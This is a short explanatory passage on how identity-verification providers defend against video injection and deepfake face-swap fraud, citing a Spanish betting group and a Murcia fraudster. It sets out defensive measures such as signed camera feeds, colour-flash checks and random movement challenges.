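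An injection attack avoids the test because the fake never passes in front of a camera, so providers must protect the camera feed separately. The app can refuse software that imitates a camera, check that nobody has modified the phone or the app, and have the phone's hardware sign the video so that the server can detect a substitution. These measures assume that the fraudster does not fully control the phone, although he usually owns it. The provider can also flash a random sequence of colours on the screen and look for their reflection on the face, which a video prepared in advance would not show.

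Requesting an unpredictable sequence of movements could have stopped the Spanish betting group from reusing its recordings, since a video made for a fake job application is unlikely to contain that sequence. This defence is weaker against live face-swapping software like the Murcia fraudster's, which copies whatever its user does.
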